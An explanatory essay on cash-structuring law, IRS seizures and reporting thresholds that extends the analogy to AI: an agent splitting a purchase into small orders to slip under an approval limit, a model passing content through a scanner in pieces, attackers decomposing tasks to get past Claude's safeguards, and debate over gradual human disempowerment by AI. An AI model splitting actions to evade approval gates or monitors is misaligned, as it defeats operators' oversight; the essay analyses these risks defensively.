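*§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the Code of Federal Regulations covers the simplest kind of splitting. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. It totals cash in and cash out separately. All its branches count as one bank, and deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day.

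Suppose the owner of a shop makes three cash deposits of $9,500:

| Where and when | Does a bank have to report them automatically? |
|---|---|
| One branch, one day | Yes, as $28,500 |
| Three branches of one bank, one day | Yes, as $28,500, if the bank knows they are for the same person |
| One bank, on Saturday, Sunday and Monday | Yes, as $28,500, because all three count as Monday's |
| One bank, on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | No |
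| Three different banks, one day | No |

The rule depends on what the bank knows. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 into one account and $6,000 into another later the same day. If the bank knows he made both deposits, it must report $11,000.

Two other parts of the law cover deposits that a bank doesn't have to add up. The first requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report about transactions that might indicate money laundering, tax evasion or another crime, as the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) explains in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). A run of deposits just below $10,000 could qualify, but somebody at the bank has to notice it and decide whether it is suspicious.

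Since 1986 it has also been a crime, called structuring, to split a transaction to keep a bank from reporting it. Structuring can cover deposits on different days or at different banks, because the offense depends on the customer's purpose. The three deposits on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are a crime if the shop owner split up $28,500 to avoid a report, but legal if the shop took in $9,500 each day and the owner deposited it every evening.

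### Ratzlaf's cashier's checks

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court described how Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in October 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check, which a bank issues and guarantees, without reporting it. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks.

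The banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf went from bank to bank buying checks for $9,500 each. At some banks, he and his wife tried to buy one check each, learned that the bank would have to file a report, and canceled. They paid off $76,000 of the debt with the $9,500 checks, which works out to eight checks. A few weeks later, Ratzlaf gave cash to three other people to buy more checks, and the couple bought another five over a week.

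Ratzlaf admitted splitting the transactions to avoid the reports. He argued that he hadn't known this was illegal, and the law at the time punished only people who violated it "willfully". Ten federal appeals courts had ruled that prosecutors didn't need to prove a defendant knew the splitting was illegal, and one had disagreed.

In January 1994 the Supreme Court sided with Ratzlaf by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". Her main example was a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might split deposits because they fear the bank's reports would attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The law also often allows people to split transactions to avoid a rule. In 1873 the Court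 found nothing illegal in paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more.

Justice Blackmun replied for the four dissenters that nobody commits this crime by accident. To be convicted of structuring, a person must have known that banks report large cash transactions and set out to prevent a report, and so had fair warning that the law regulates cash. Blackmun also thought that proving a defendant knew structuring was illegal would be difficult or impossible in most cases.

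Later that year, Congress agreed with the dissenters and removed the "willfully" requirement for structuring. Prosecutors now have to prove that the person split the transaction, knew that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and meant to avoid the report. They don't have to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal, or that the money came from a crime. This makes the law much easier to enforce, but it also makes Ginsburg's business owner a criminal, though the owner might not have known that making two trips to the bank could be an offense.

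### Seizures from small businesses

To convict someone of structuring, prosecutors have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the person split the deposits to avoid the reporting requirement. Taking the money requires much less proof. A judge can approve a seizure if there is probable cause to suspect structuring. The government can then keep the money through a civil case, without charging anyone with a crime, by showing that structuring more likely than not occurred.

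TIGTA examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used this power by reviewing a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized property mainly because of structuring. Auditors could tell whether another crime was involved in 278 of them. They found an illegal source or other illegal activity in 26, and the money was lawful in the other 252 (91%).

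The IRS found tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million without evidence of any crime except the alleged structuring. Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations.

The IRS had relied mainly on patterns in bank records. TIGTA reviewed the documents that supported the seizures in 235 investigations:

| What the documents included | Share of investigations |
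|---|---|
| Transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 89% |
| Transactions on consecutive days | 86% |
| Several transactions on the same day | 64% |
| Same-day transactions that the bank had added up and reported | 37% |
| Some single transactions above $10,000 | 29% |
| An interview with the owner before the seizure | 3% |

Investigators should have hesitated over the 29%, because someone determined to avoid reports wouldn't make deposits that guarantee one. The 37% is weaker evidence of innocence, since customers generally don't know that banks add up their transactions.

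Agents usually interviewed the owners after taking the money. In 54 of 229 interviews, the owner gave a reasonable explanation that the agents could have looked into, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash the business could carry. In 43 of those 54, TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered the explanation. Some other owners said that a friend or a bank employee had advised them to keep deposits below $10,000.

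An owner whose money was lawful could still be guilty of structuring. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew about the reports and admitted deliberately staying under the limit. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reported that Richard Weber, who led the IRS's criminal investigators, responded that the law doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. He was right about the law, but Congress required the reports to help catch criminals, and TIGTA concluded that the seizures mostly weren't doing that.

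The 91% also doesn't measure how much structuring in general is harmless, because the sample left out seizures that rested mainly on another offense, such as money laundering, where criminals would be more common. It does show what can happen when investigators treat the pattern alone as enough for a seizure.

Only one of the 252 owners took the case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. Agencies that helped with a case could receive up to 80% of the money the government kept, which gave them little reason to look hard for an innocent explanation.

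In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures of this kind fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. The IRS later wrote to about 1,860 owners, inviting them to ask for their money back. A refund years later returns the money, but it doesn't reopen a shop that closed because it couldn't pay its suppliers.

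A later IRS chief could have reversed the policy, so some members of Congress wanted to write it into law. Money Laundering News (2017) describes one such bill, the RESPECT Act, which its supporters reintroduced that April. Congress enacted the bill's limits in 2019 as part of the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other crime. Owners can also get a court hearing within 30 days of asking for one. The limits apply only to seizures by the IRS, and structuring lawful money is still a crime.

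### Raising and lowering the threshold

The government has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation, so it covers far more ordinary business than it did in the 1970s. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Warren Davidson said that financial institutions file over 21 million cash reports a year and that law enforcement looks at only 5.4% of them, a figure he attributed to Congress's auditors (EIN Presswire, *National Security, Illicit Finance, and International Financial Institutions Subcommittee Reviews Financial Crimes Enforcement Network Operations*). The low percentage suggests that the government, like a user facing hundreds of permission prompts, receives far more than it can read. The other reports may still be useful, because an investigator may need an old one years later.

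In October 2025 nine senators proposed raising the threshold to $30,000 and adjusting it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). In January 2026 a House committee advanced a separate bill to raise it, according to its sponsor's statement, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026). In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was also working on increases, which might depend on how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The general threshold was then still $10,000.

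With a threshold of $30,000, a bank would no longer have to report the shop owner's three deposits even if they all arrived on the same day. Honest businesses would generate far fewer reports, but anyone splitting a large sum would need only about a third as many deposits. Bessent's idea of considering how long a customer has been with the bank seems more promising because it uses information that the size of a deposit doesn't provide, although a launderer can get around it by buying an old business.

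Since 2025, however, FinCEN has issued temporary orders that set a much lower threshold for certain check cashers, currency exchanges and money transmitters near the Mexican border. An order that ran from March to September 2026 covered parts of four states and set the threshold at $1,000, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order*. Its replacement keeps that threshold until March 1, 2027, but covers only parts of Texas and New Mexico, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest Border*.

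A lower threshold makes splitting more work. Someone with $28,500 needs three transactions to stay within a $10,000 limit, but 29 to stay below $1,000. People can still split their transactions, and FinCEN encourages the businesses to report customers who seem to be keeping theirs under $1,000. A lower threshold also produces reports about many people who are only cashing a paycheck or sending money to relatives.

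### What adding up requires

A rule that adds up small actions needs a time window, a common measure and a way to link related actions. Ratzlaf's checks show how each can fail. The time window was one business day, but he and his wife bought some of the checks over a week. The measure was cash, but he exchanged his cash for cashier's checks, which the casino could accept without a report. The banks could not link the purchases because none knew about the checks bought at the others or had reason to connect Ratzlaf with the three people who bought checks for him.

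A longer window catches more splitting but also more ordinary business. With a window of one business day, a customer can deposit exactly $10,000 every business day, or about $2.5 million a year, without triggering an automatic report. If the rule added up a whole month's deposits instead and kept the $10,000 limit, it would catch this customer, but it would also cover a café that deposits $500 a day, which comes to $10,500 over 21 business days. Adding a higher monthly limit to the daily one would avoid reporting the café but would miss anyone patient enough to stay below both limits.

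A fixed window can also separate deposits made close together. If a customer deposits $9,500 on Tuesday afternoon and again on Wednesday morning, the bank doesn't add them up because they fall on different business days, even though they are less than a day apart. A rolling window, which always covers the previous 24 hours, would include both. A privacy budget doesn't have this problem because it never resets, but a bank can hardly treat a customer's lifetime cash deposits as one transaction.

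Banks can easily add up deposits because they are all in dollars. A deleted file, an email to a client and a change to someone's access rights have no common unit, so they are much harder to add up. An operator could give each action a risk score, but the total would be only as accurate as the scores.

Linking deposits can also intrude on people's privacy. To add up deposits at different banks, somebody would have to combine the banks' records on every customer, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Even then, a criminal could pay other people to make the deposits.

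Even if a bank could link related deposits perfectly, it still wouldn't know why a customer kept making small ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 businesses launder money, and that 90 of those 100 make repeated deposits just below $10,000, as do 2% of the honest businesses. A bank that flags this pattern will flag 90 launderers and 1,998 honest businesses, so only about 4% of the flagged businesses are laundering money.

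These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever honest customers greatly outnumber criminals. A 4% chance may justify a closer look or a question to the owner, but it doesn't justify taking the money, since the government would take it from 22 honest businesses for every launderer. The IRS told TIGTA that it often seized money before speaking to the owner so that nobody could move it first. That is a real concern, and a short freeze with a quick hearing would address it with much less harm to innocent people.

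### Agents with a spending limit

The same problem can arise when an AI agent has a limit on what it may spend without approval. Suppose the limit is $500 per purchase and the agent needs parts that cost $1,200. The approval gate blocks the order and prompts the agent for an alternative, so the agent places three orders of $400 each.

The agent may not have intended to get around the operator. It may have treated the limit as a technical obstacle, like a website's cap on order size. The OpenAI model that got something past a scanner by handling it in pieces told its user what it was doing, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide wrongdoing.

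The operator doesn't have to establish the agent's intent, because the agent won't be prosecuted. The operator can add a running budget of, say, $1,000 a week and require approval for any purchase that would exceed it. The first two orders bring the total to $800, and the third would exceed the budget, so it goes to a person. If the purchase was reasonable, that person has only had to answer one extra prompt.

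The operator still has to choose the budget's time window and what counts toward the budget. Under a weekly budget, an agent that splits a purchase across two weeks would get a fresh budget for the second half. If an agent signs a one-year contract at $90 a month, the budget should count the full $1,080 at signup rather than only the first payment.

An operator can link related transactions more easily than a bank can. A monitor that covers only one session would restart its total from zero in the next, and might miss purchases by other agents working on the same task. But the operator decides which payment cards its agents can use. If they all share one card with a weekly limit, the limit applies to their combined spending across all sessions.

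An AI company that serves the public has a much harder job because it doesn't control its customers' accounts. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers presented their work to Claude as separate, innocent-looking tasks. MITRE, which catalogs cyberattacks, includes this technique in its summary of the campaign. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when such requests resemble ordinary use and a company can't link them, stronger protection blocks more innocent users.

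AI companies could require proof of identity for the riskiest uses, as banks do for their customers. That would make it harder for one person to pose as many, but it would exclude some legitimate users and give the company more personal data to protect. It also wouldn't help much against people who work together. Ratzlaf's three helpers could all have shown genuine identification without the banks learning whose cash it was.

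## Handing society's decisions to AI one step at a time

Ratzlaf intended his cashier's checks to add up to $76,000, but in the largest case that researchers have proposed for AI, nobody intends the combined result. Companies, governments and ordinary users each hand some work to AI because it does it better or more cheaply. Each decision is sensible by itself, like the move from manual approval to auto mode in Claude Code. But together these decisions could leave people unable to take the work back or to make their institutions respond to them.

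Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. Their argument is about the future, so there is no incident to investigate and no false-negative rate to measure. They think the loss of control would be global and permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts with the reasons institutions serve people today. People can vote and choose what to buy, and institutions also need their work and cooperation. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a company needs workers, who could quit. Cultural movements also need living followers, so one that told its followers to stop working and eating would die out.

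A government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxing what their people earn. If AI did most of the work, many more governments could end up in that position.

Each decision to replace people with AI makes sense to whoever makes it. If a city's benefits office can use AI to process claims faster and with fewer errors, for example, residents get their money sooner and the city saves on salaries. A company has even less choice, because a competitor that automates can undercut it.

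These changes can also reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for rules that favor its wider use. AI-written news and entertainment can make handing decisions to AI seem normal. A state with automated police has less to fear from protesters. By the time people want to reverse these changes, they may have lost the wages, the power to strike and the trained staff they would need to do it.

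Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They also argue that alignment, meaning that AI systems do what their designers intend, would not be enough to prevent it. For example, an AI system that processes benefit claims exactly as the city wants still replaces the office's staff.

### Sudden and slow catastrophes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause either outcome. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until an event that a healthier society would have survived triggers a collapse.

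Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, and hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

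Gradual disempowerment can happen without the collapse that ends this scenario. The electricity could stay on, the courts could keep issuing judgments and the economy could keep growing, while people had less and less say in any of it. That would be harder to notice than a series of blackouts.

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation to climate change, in which no single emission matters much but the total does. Governments can measure emissions in tons and limit the total, but nobody has a similar unit for decisions handed to AI.

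### The train to Ithaca

Economists described this kind of trap long before modern AI. The loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York, prompted Kahn (1966) to write *The tyranny of small decisions*. The train was the one reliable way in and out of town in bad weather, but in good weather travelers often drove or took a bus or plane, so the railroad earned too little to keep the service going. Kahn thought that he and others would have paid something every year to keep the train available, but the only choice they had was how to make each trip.

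Kahn makes the point more generally in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). If a hundred consumers each make a small choice, the market may combine those choices into one large decision that the same people would not necessarily have voted for.

Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* argues that markets present people with small decisions and only a government can put the big one to voters, though governments often fail to do so because of special interests or a lack of foresight. For AI, the big decision might be how many of a country's public services should be able to run without it, a question no city faces when it automates its benefits office.

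### What it is worth to keep an option open

Kahn's travelers lost an option they valued even on days when they didn't use it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how to value this kind of option for natural areas, which may be impossible to restore once developed. They showed that someone who expects to learn more later should count the loss of the option as a cost of developing now, even if they don't mind taking risks.

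Suppose the city can hand its benefits office to AI and dismiss the staff for good. Doing so is worth $10 million in each of two periods. Keeping the staff is worth $4 million in the first period. In the second, it is worth $30 million if the staff turn out to catch serious problems that the AI misses, and nothing otherwise. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the city will know which is true before the second period starts.

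| What the city does | Now | Later, if the staff prove valuable | Later, if they don't | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the work for good | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keeps the staff whatever it learns | 4 | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| Keeps the staff, then decides | 4 | 30 | 10 | 24 |
| Hands over the work but can take it back | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

If the city's review ignores what it could learn later, the city compares $20 million for handing the work to AI now with $19 million for keeping the staff, and hands it over. But the city could keep the staff for now and switch to AI if they turn out to be useless, which makes waiting worth $24 million. Although every number in the review is correct, following it costs the city $4 million on average.

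Whether the city should wait depends on *p*, the chance that the staff prove valuable. Waiting and then deciding is worth 4 + 30*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 20 only when *p* is above 30%. Under the flawed review, the city would wait only when *p* is above 53%. The two approaches give different answers when *p* is between those figures, so the option matters most when the choice is fairly close.

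The last row has the highest value. If the city can take the work back, it should hand it over immediately and collect the savings while it learns. Handing it over now is at least as good as waiting even if keeping the ability to take it back costs up to $6 million, for example to keep some staff in practice. The case for caution therefore depends heavily on whether the city could take the work back, and on whether it would learn the truth, which may be difficult once nobody is checking the AI's decisions by hand.

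### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also studied how AI could help people stage coups, disputes much of the argument in his *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He accepts that people might stop earning wages, but argues that by default they would still own the companies, land and computers. AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems did earn income, governments could tax it and give the money to people. If people have most of the money, they can also decide which culture to pay for.

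Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, so people would need the state more just as it needed them less. Another defender of the paper argued that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

Kulveit answered that culture largely shapes what people want to buy, so whoever makes most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. Davidson responded that people would still own the AI systems making the culture. That is reassuring only if the owners care about more than profit, and the owners of today's social media give little reason to expect that.

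Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power would keep real power. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government raises or spends it. A critic pointed out that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave up powers knowing what could happen if they refused. So the example shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but also that powerful people tend to notice when they are losing power and fight back.

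Davidson's objection is strongest against the claim that *everyone* would lose power. He finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if their AI did what they wanted. He guesses this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But he largely accepts that most citizens could lose their influence to a small elite without anyone staging a coup, so the argument still mostly holds for people outside that elite.

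### Whether AI would warn people in time

If AI is aligned, it could also warn people that they are about to lose control. Davidson expects leaders to have truthful, highly capable assistants, and thinks these leaders would act on such a warning out of self-interest. Only a few countries and companies would have to agree, and because they would deal with each other repeatedly, they could punish any that broke a deal.

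Defenders of the argument answer that a warning is often not enough. Climate scientists have warned governments for decades, and governments still do less than the scientists say is necessary. An assistant might also serve an institution rather than the person asking. Kulveit imagines a citizen whose AI agrees that the government needs major reform. Because government-aligned systems oversee the AI, it declines to help and offers mental health advice instead.

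Competition is a more serious problem. One participant in the debate imagines two rival teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that people stay in charge. Team A wins, although its people no longer run it. Even a small handicap can be decisive if it compounds. If the teams start at the same size and Team A grows 2% a month faster, it will be about twice as large as Team B after three years.

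One of the main points of disagreement is whether real competition works like this. A government can require every company in its territory to keep people in charge, so that none is at a disadvantage, but such a rule is much harder to impose between rival countries. Critics also note that owners who delegate every decision, as Team A's people do, can keep their power as long as the AI acts for them and they decide how to spend the profits.

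Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version of the scenario and found it better than he expected. In it, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. Some still want the truth, and some companies sell it to them, but other people treat their warnings as an attack. Those who hold back from handing over more decisions become a shrinking minority. This could happen without AI deceiving anyone against their will, as long as AI companies keep selling products only partly aligned with their users' interests. Davidson doubts that this would last, since AI systems could work on alignment too.

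He suggests leaving most of the problem until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. This option-value argument is a good one if people will still be able to respond later, but waiting is much less safe if the process gradually removes that ability, as Kulveit and colleagues claim.

### Institutions that adapt and people who resist

Other critics think people who warn of gradual disempowerment underrate society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they expect the pace of that transformation to depend more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They describe institutions as an important source of stability that also needs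 serious reform.

Kapoor and colleagues don't discuss gradual disempowerment in the essay, and their view only partly addresses it. Slow change gives people more time to notice a problem, but Ithaca's travelers had years to notice that their train was in trouble. Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some bottlenecks, such as slow drug testing, to get the benefits of AI sooner. That is reasonable for drugs, but someone trying to make an agency more efficient may struggle to tell a bottleneck that delays a good treatment from one that keeps a human official involved.

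The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, shares this outlook and compares AI to electricity and the internet. Societies adapted to both and became unable to do without them, but few people regret this, so dependence alone is not the harm. The worry about AI is that it could replace the people who would decide what to do about the dependence.

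Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both leave out conflict. Their scenarios contain many feedback loops that make things worse but none in which people resist. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better placed to organize than the workers in earlier revolts. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform global outcome less likely.

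This is a fair criticism, and differences between regions would also let countries compare their results with those of a country that kept its human-run services, and learn from it. But the examples of resistance are less reassuring than they look. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them, and AI might remove that leverage. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, before most people have a reason to resist.

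Jedlička's other theme, lock-in, supports Kulveit's side. In 1846 Parliament settled a conflict between British railway companies over the width of their tracks. Once a network has grown around such a choice, reversing the choice means changing everything connected to the network. A city that wanted to take its benefits office back from an AI might find that the courts, banks and landlords it dealt with had built their systems around the AI.

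### Cases in which people took work back

A few organizations have recently reversed a handover to AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 the company started recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive said cutting costs had lowered quality. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system. A union had challenged the cuts, and the bank admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary.

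So people can take work back from AI, at least when conditions are close to ideal, with customers who complain quickly, a single company that can make the decision, and plenty of people who still know how to do the job. Neither case is much evidence of whether a whole society could do the same after 20 years, and companies that continue with AI don't make the news.

Skills can fade much sooner than that. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. Working without AI, experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centers introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The patients were different in the two periods, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.

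### Why reviewing each deployment doesn't settle the matter

A careful official could review each proposed use of AI for safety, fairness and cost, and approve only the good ones. This would prevent many harms, but it would not control how many decisions society hands to AI in total.

The difficulty is partly that most of the cost of each decision falls on others. Suppose 100 cities each consider replacing their benefits staff, which would save each city $1 million. Each replacement also shrinks the pool of experienced people that any city could hire if the AI failed. If this costs the cities $2 million in total, or $20,000 each, a city that goes ahead gains $980,000 from its own decision. But if all 100 go ahead, each city saves $1 million and loses $20,000 for each of the 100 replacements, which leaves it $1 million worse off.

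A reviewer who counted the harm to other cities would refuse. But the harm may also come all at once. If new staff can be trained only while at least 20 offices still employ people, the first 80 replacements leave that possible and the 81st makes it impossible. The 81st proposal looks exactly like the others, so its reviewer would have to know how many cities had already replaced their staff and where the limit was, and in practice nobody knows the limit.

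Each approval can also strengthen the case for the next. As staff get less practice, they make more mistakes, so the AI looks better by comparison. As other offices automate, a human office becomes slower to deal with. A reviewer who honestly compares the AI with the people available at the time may find the AI better every year, partly because of earlier approvals.

### Limits, skills and regular reviews

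The most direct remedy is a limit on total delegation, similar to the running budgets that protect databases. An agency might require people to make at least a fifth of its decisions. But it is hard to define a human decision, because an official who signs whatever the AI recommends will still be recorded as having decided. The agency could insert some deliberately wrong recommendations and measure how many the officials reject. They might reject few, since professional testers rarely refused dangerous commands in Claude Code.

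A broad limit would also block many good uses. Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. If AI makes fewer errors than people on benefit claims, requiring people to decide a set share of them means some families wrongly go without money.

A narrower limit seems more defensible, covering the functions people would need to reverse course, such as elections, courts, control of the police and army, and oversight of AI itself. It would leave most of the economy free to automate, and lawmakers could adopt it without agreeing on a unit for measuring delegation. Rival countries without such a limit would still put pressure on it.

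Maintaining human skills is easier to start with, because a single organization can do it. Airlines have pilots practice flying by hand even though the autopilot does most of the flying. A benefits office could process claims without AI for one working day in 20, which would put at most 5% of its work at risk of delay. The office would learn whether its staff can still process claims without AI, and what they catch that the AI misses. In the city's example, both measures are needed to raise the total from 20 to close to 30.

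But having the skills to take work back doesn't give anyone the power to insist on it. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes has little reason to listen to them just because they could still do the work, if more slowly. Broad ownership of AI companies, or a legal right to a share of their earnings, would address that problem more directly, although Kulveit's objection about relying on the state would still apply.

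A review of society's dependence on AI every few years would require people to look at the total, which approving proposals one at a time never does. Each review should compare the present with a fixed starting point, because small annual changes are easy to accept. If people hand over 5% of their remaining decisions each year, every annual review will show a small decline, but after 20 years people will make only 36% of the decisions they started with. Researchers have begun work on a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track such changes, though they too will have to decide what to count.

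Lawmakers reviewing a delegation also need a realistic way to end it. They could make each major delegation expire unless they renewed it, as they do with some surveillance powers. But if the old staff have left and nobody can replace them, letting the delegation expire would close the benefits office, so legislatures would vote to renew. The first review should therefore happen before the staff leave, and each renewal should depend on a recent test showing that the office can run without the AI.
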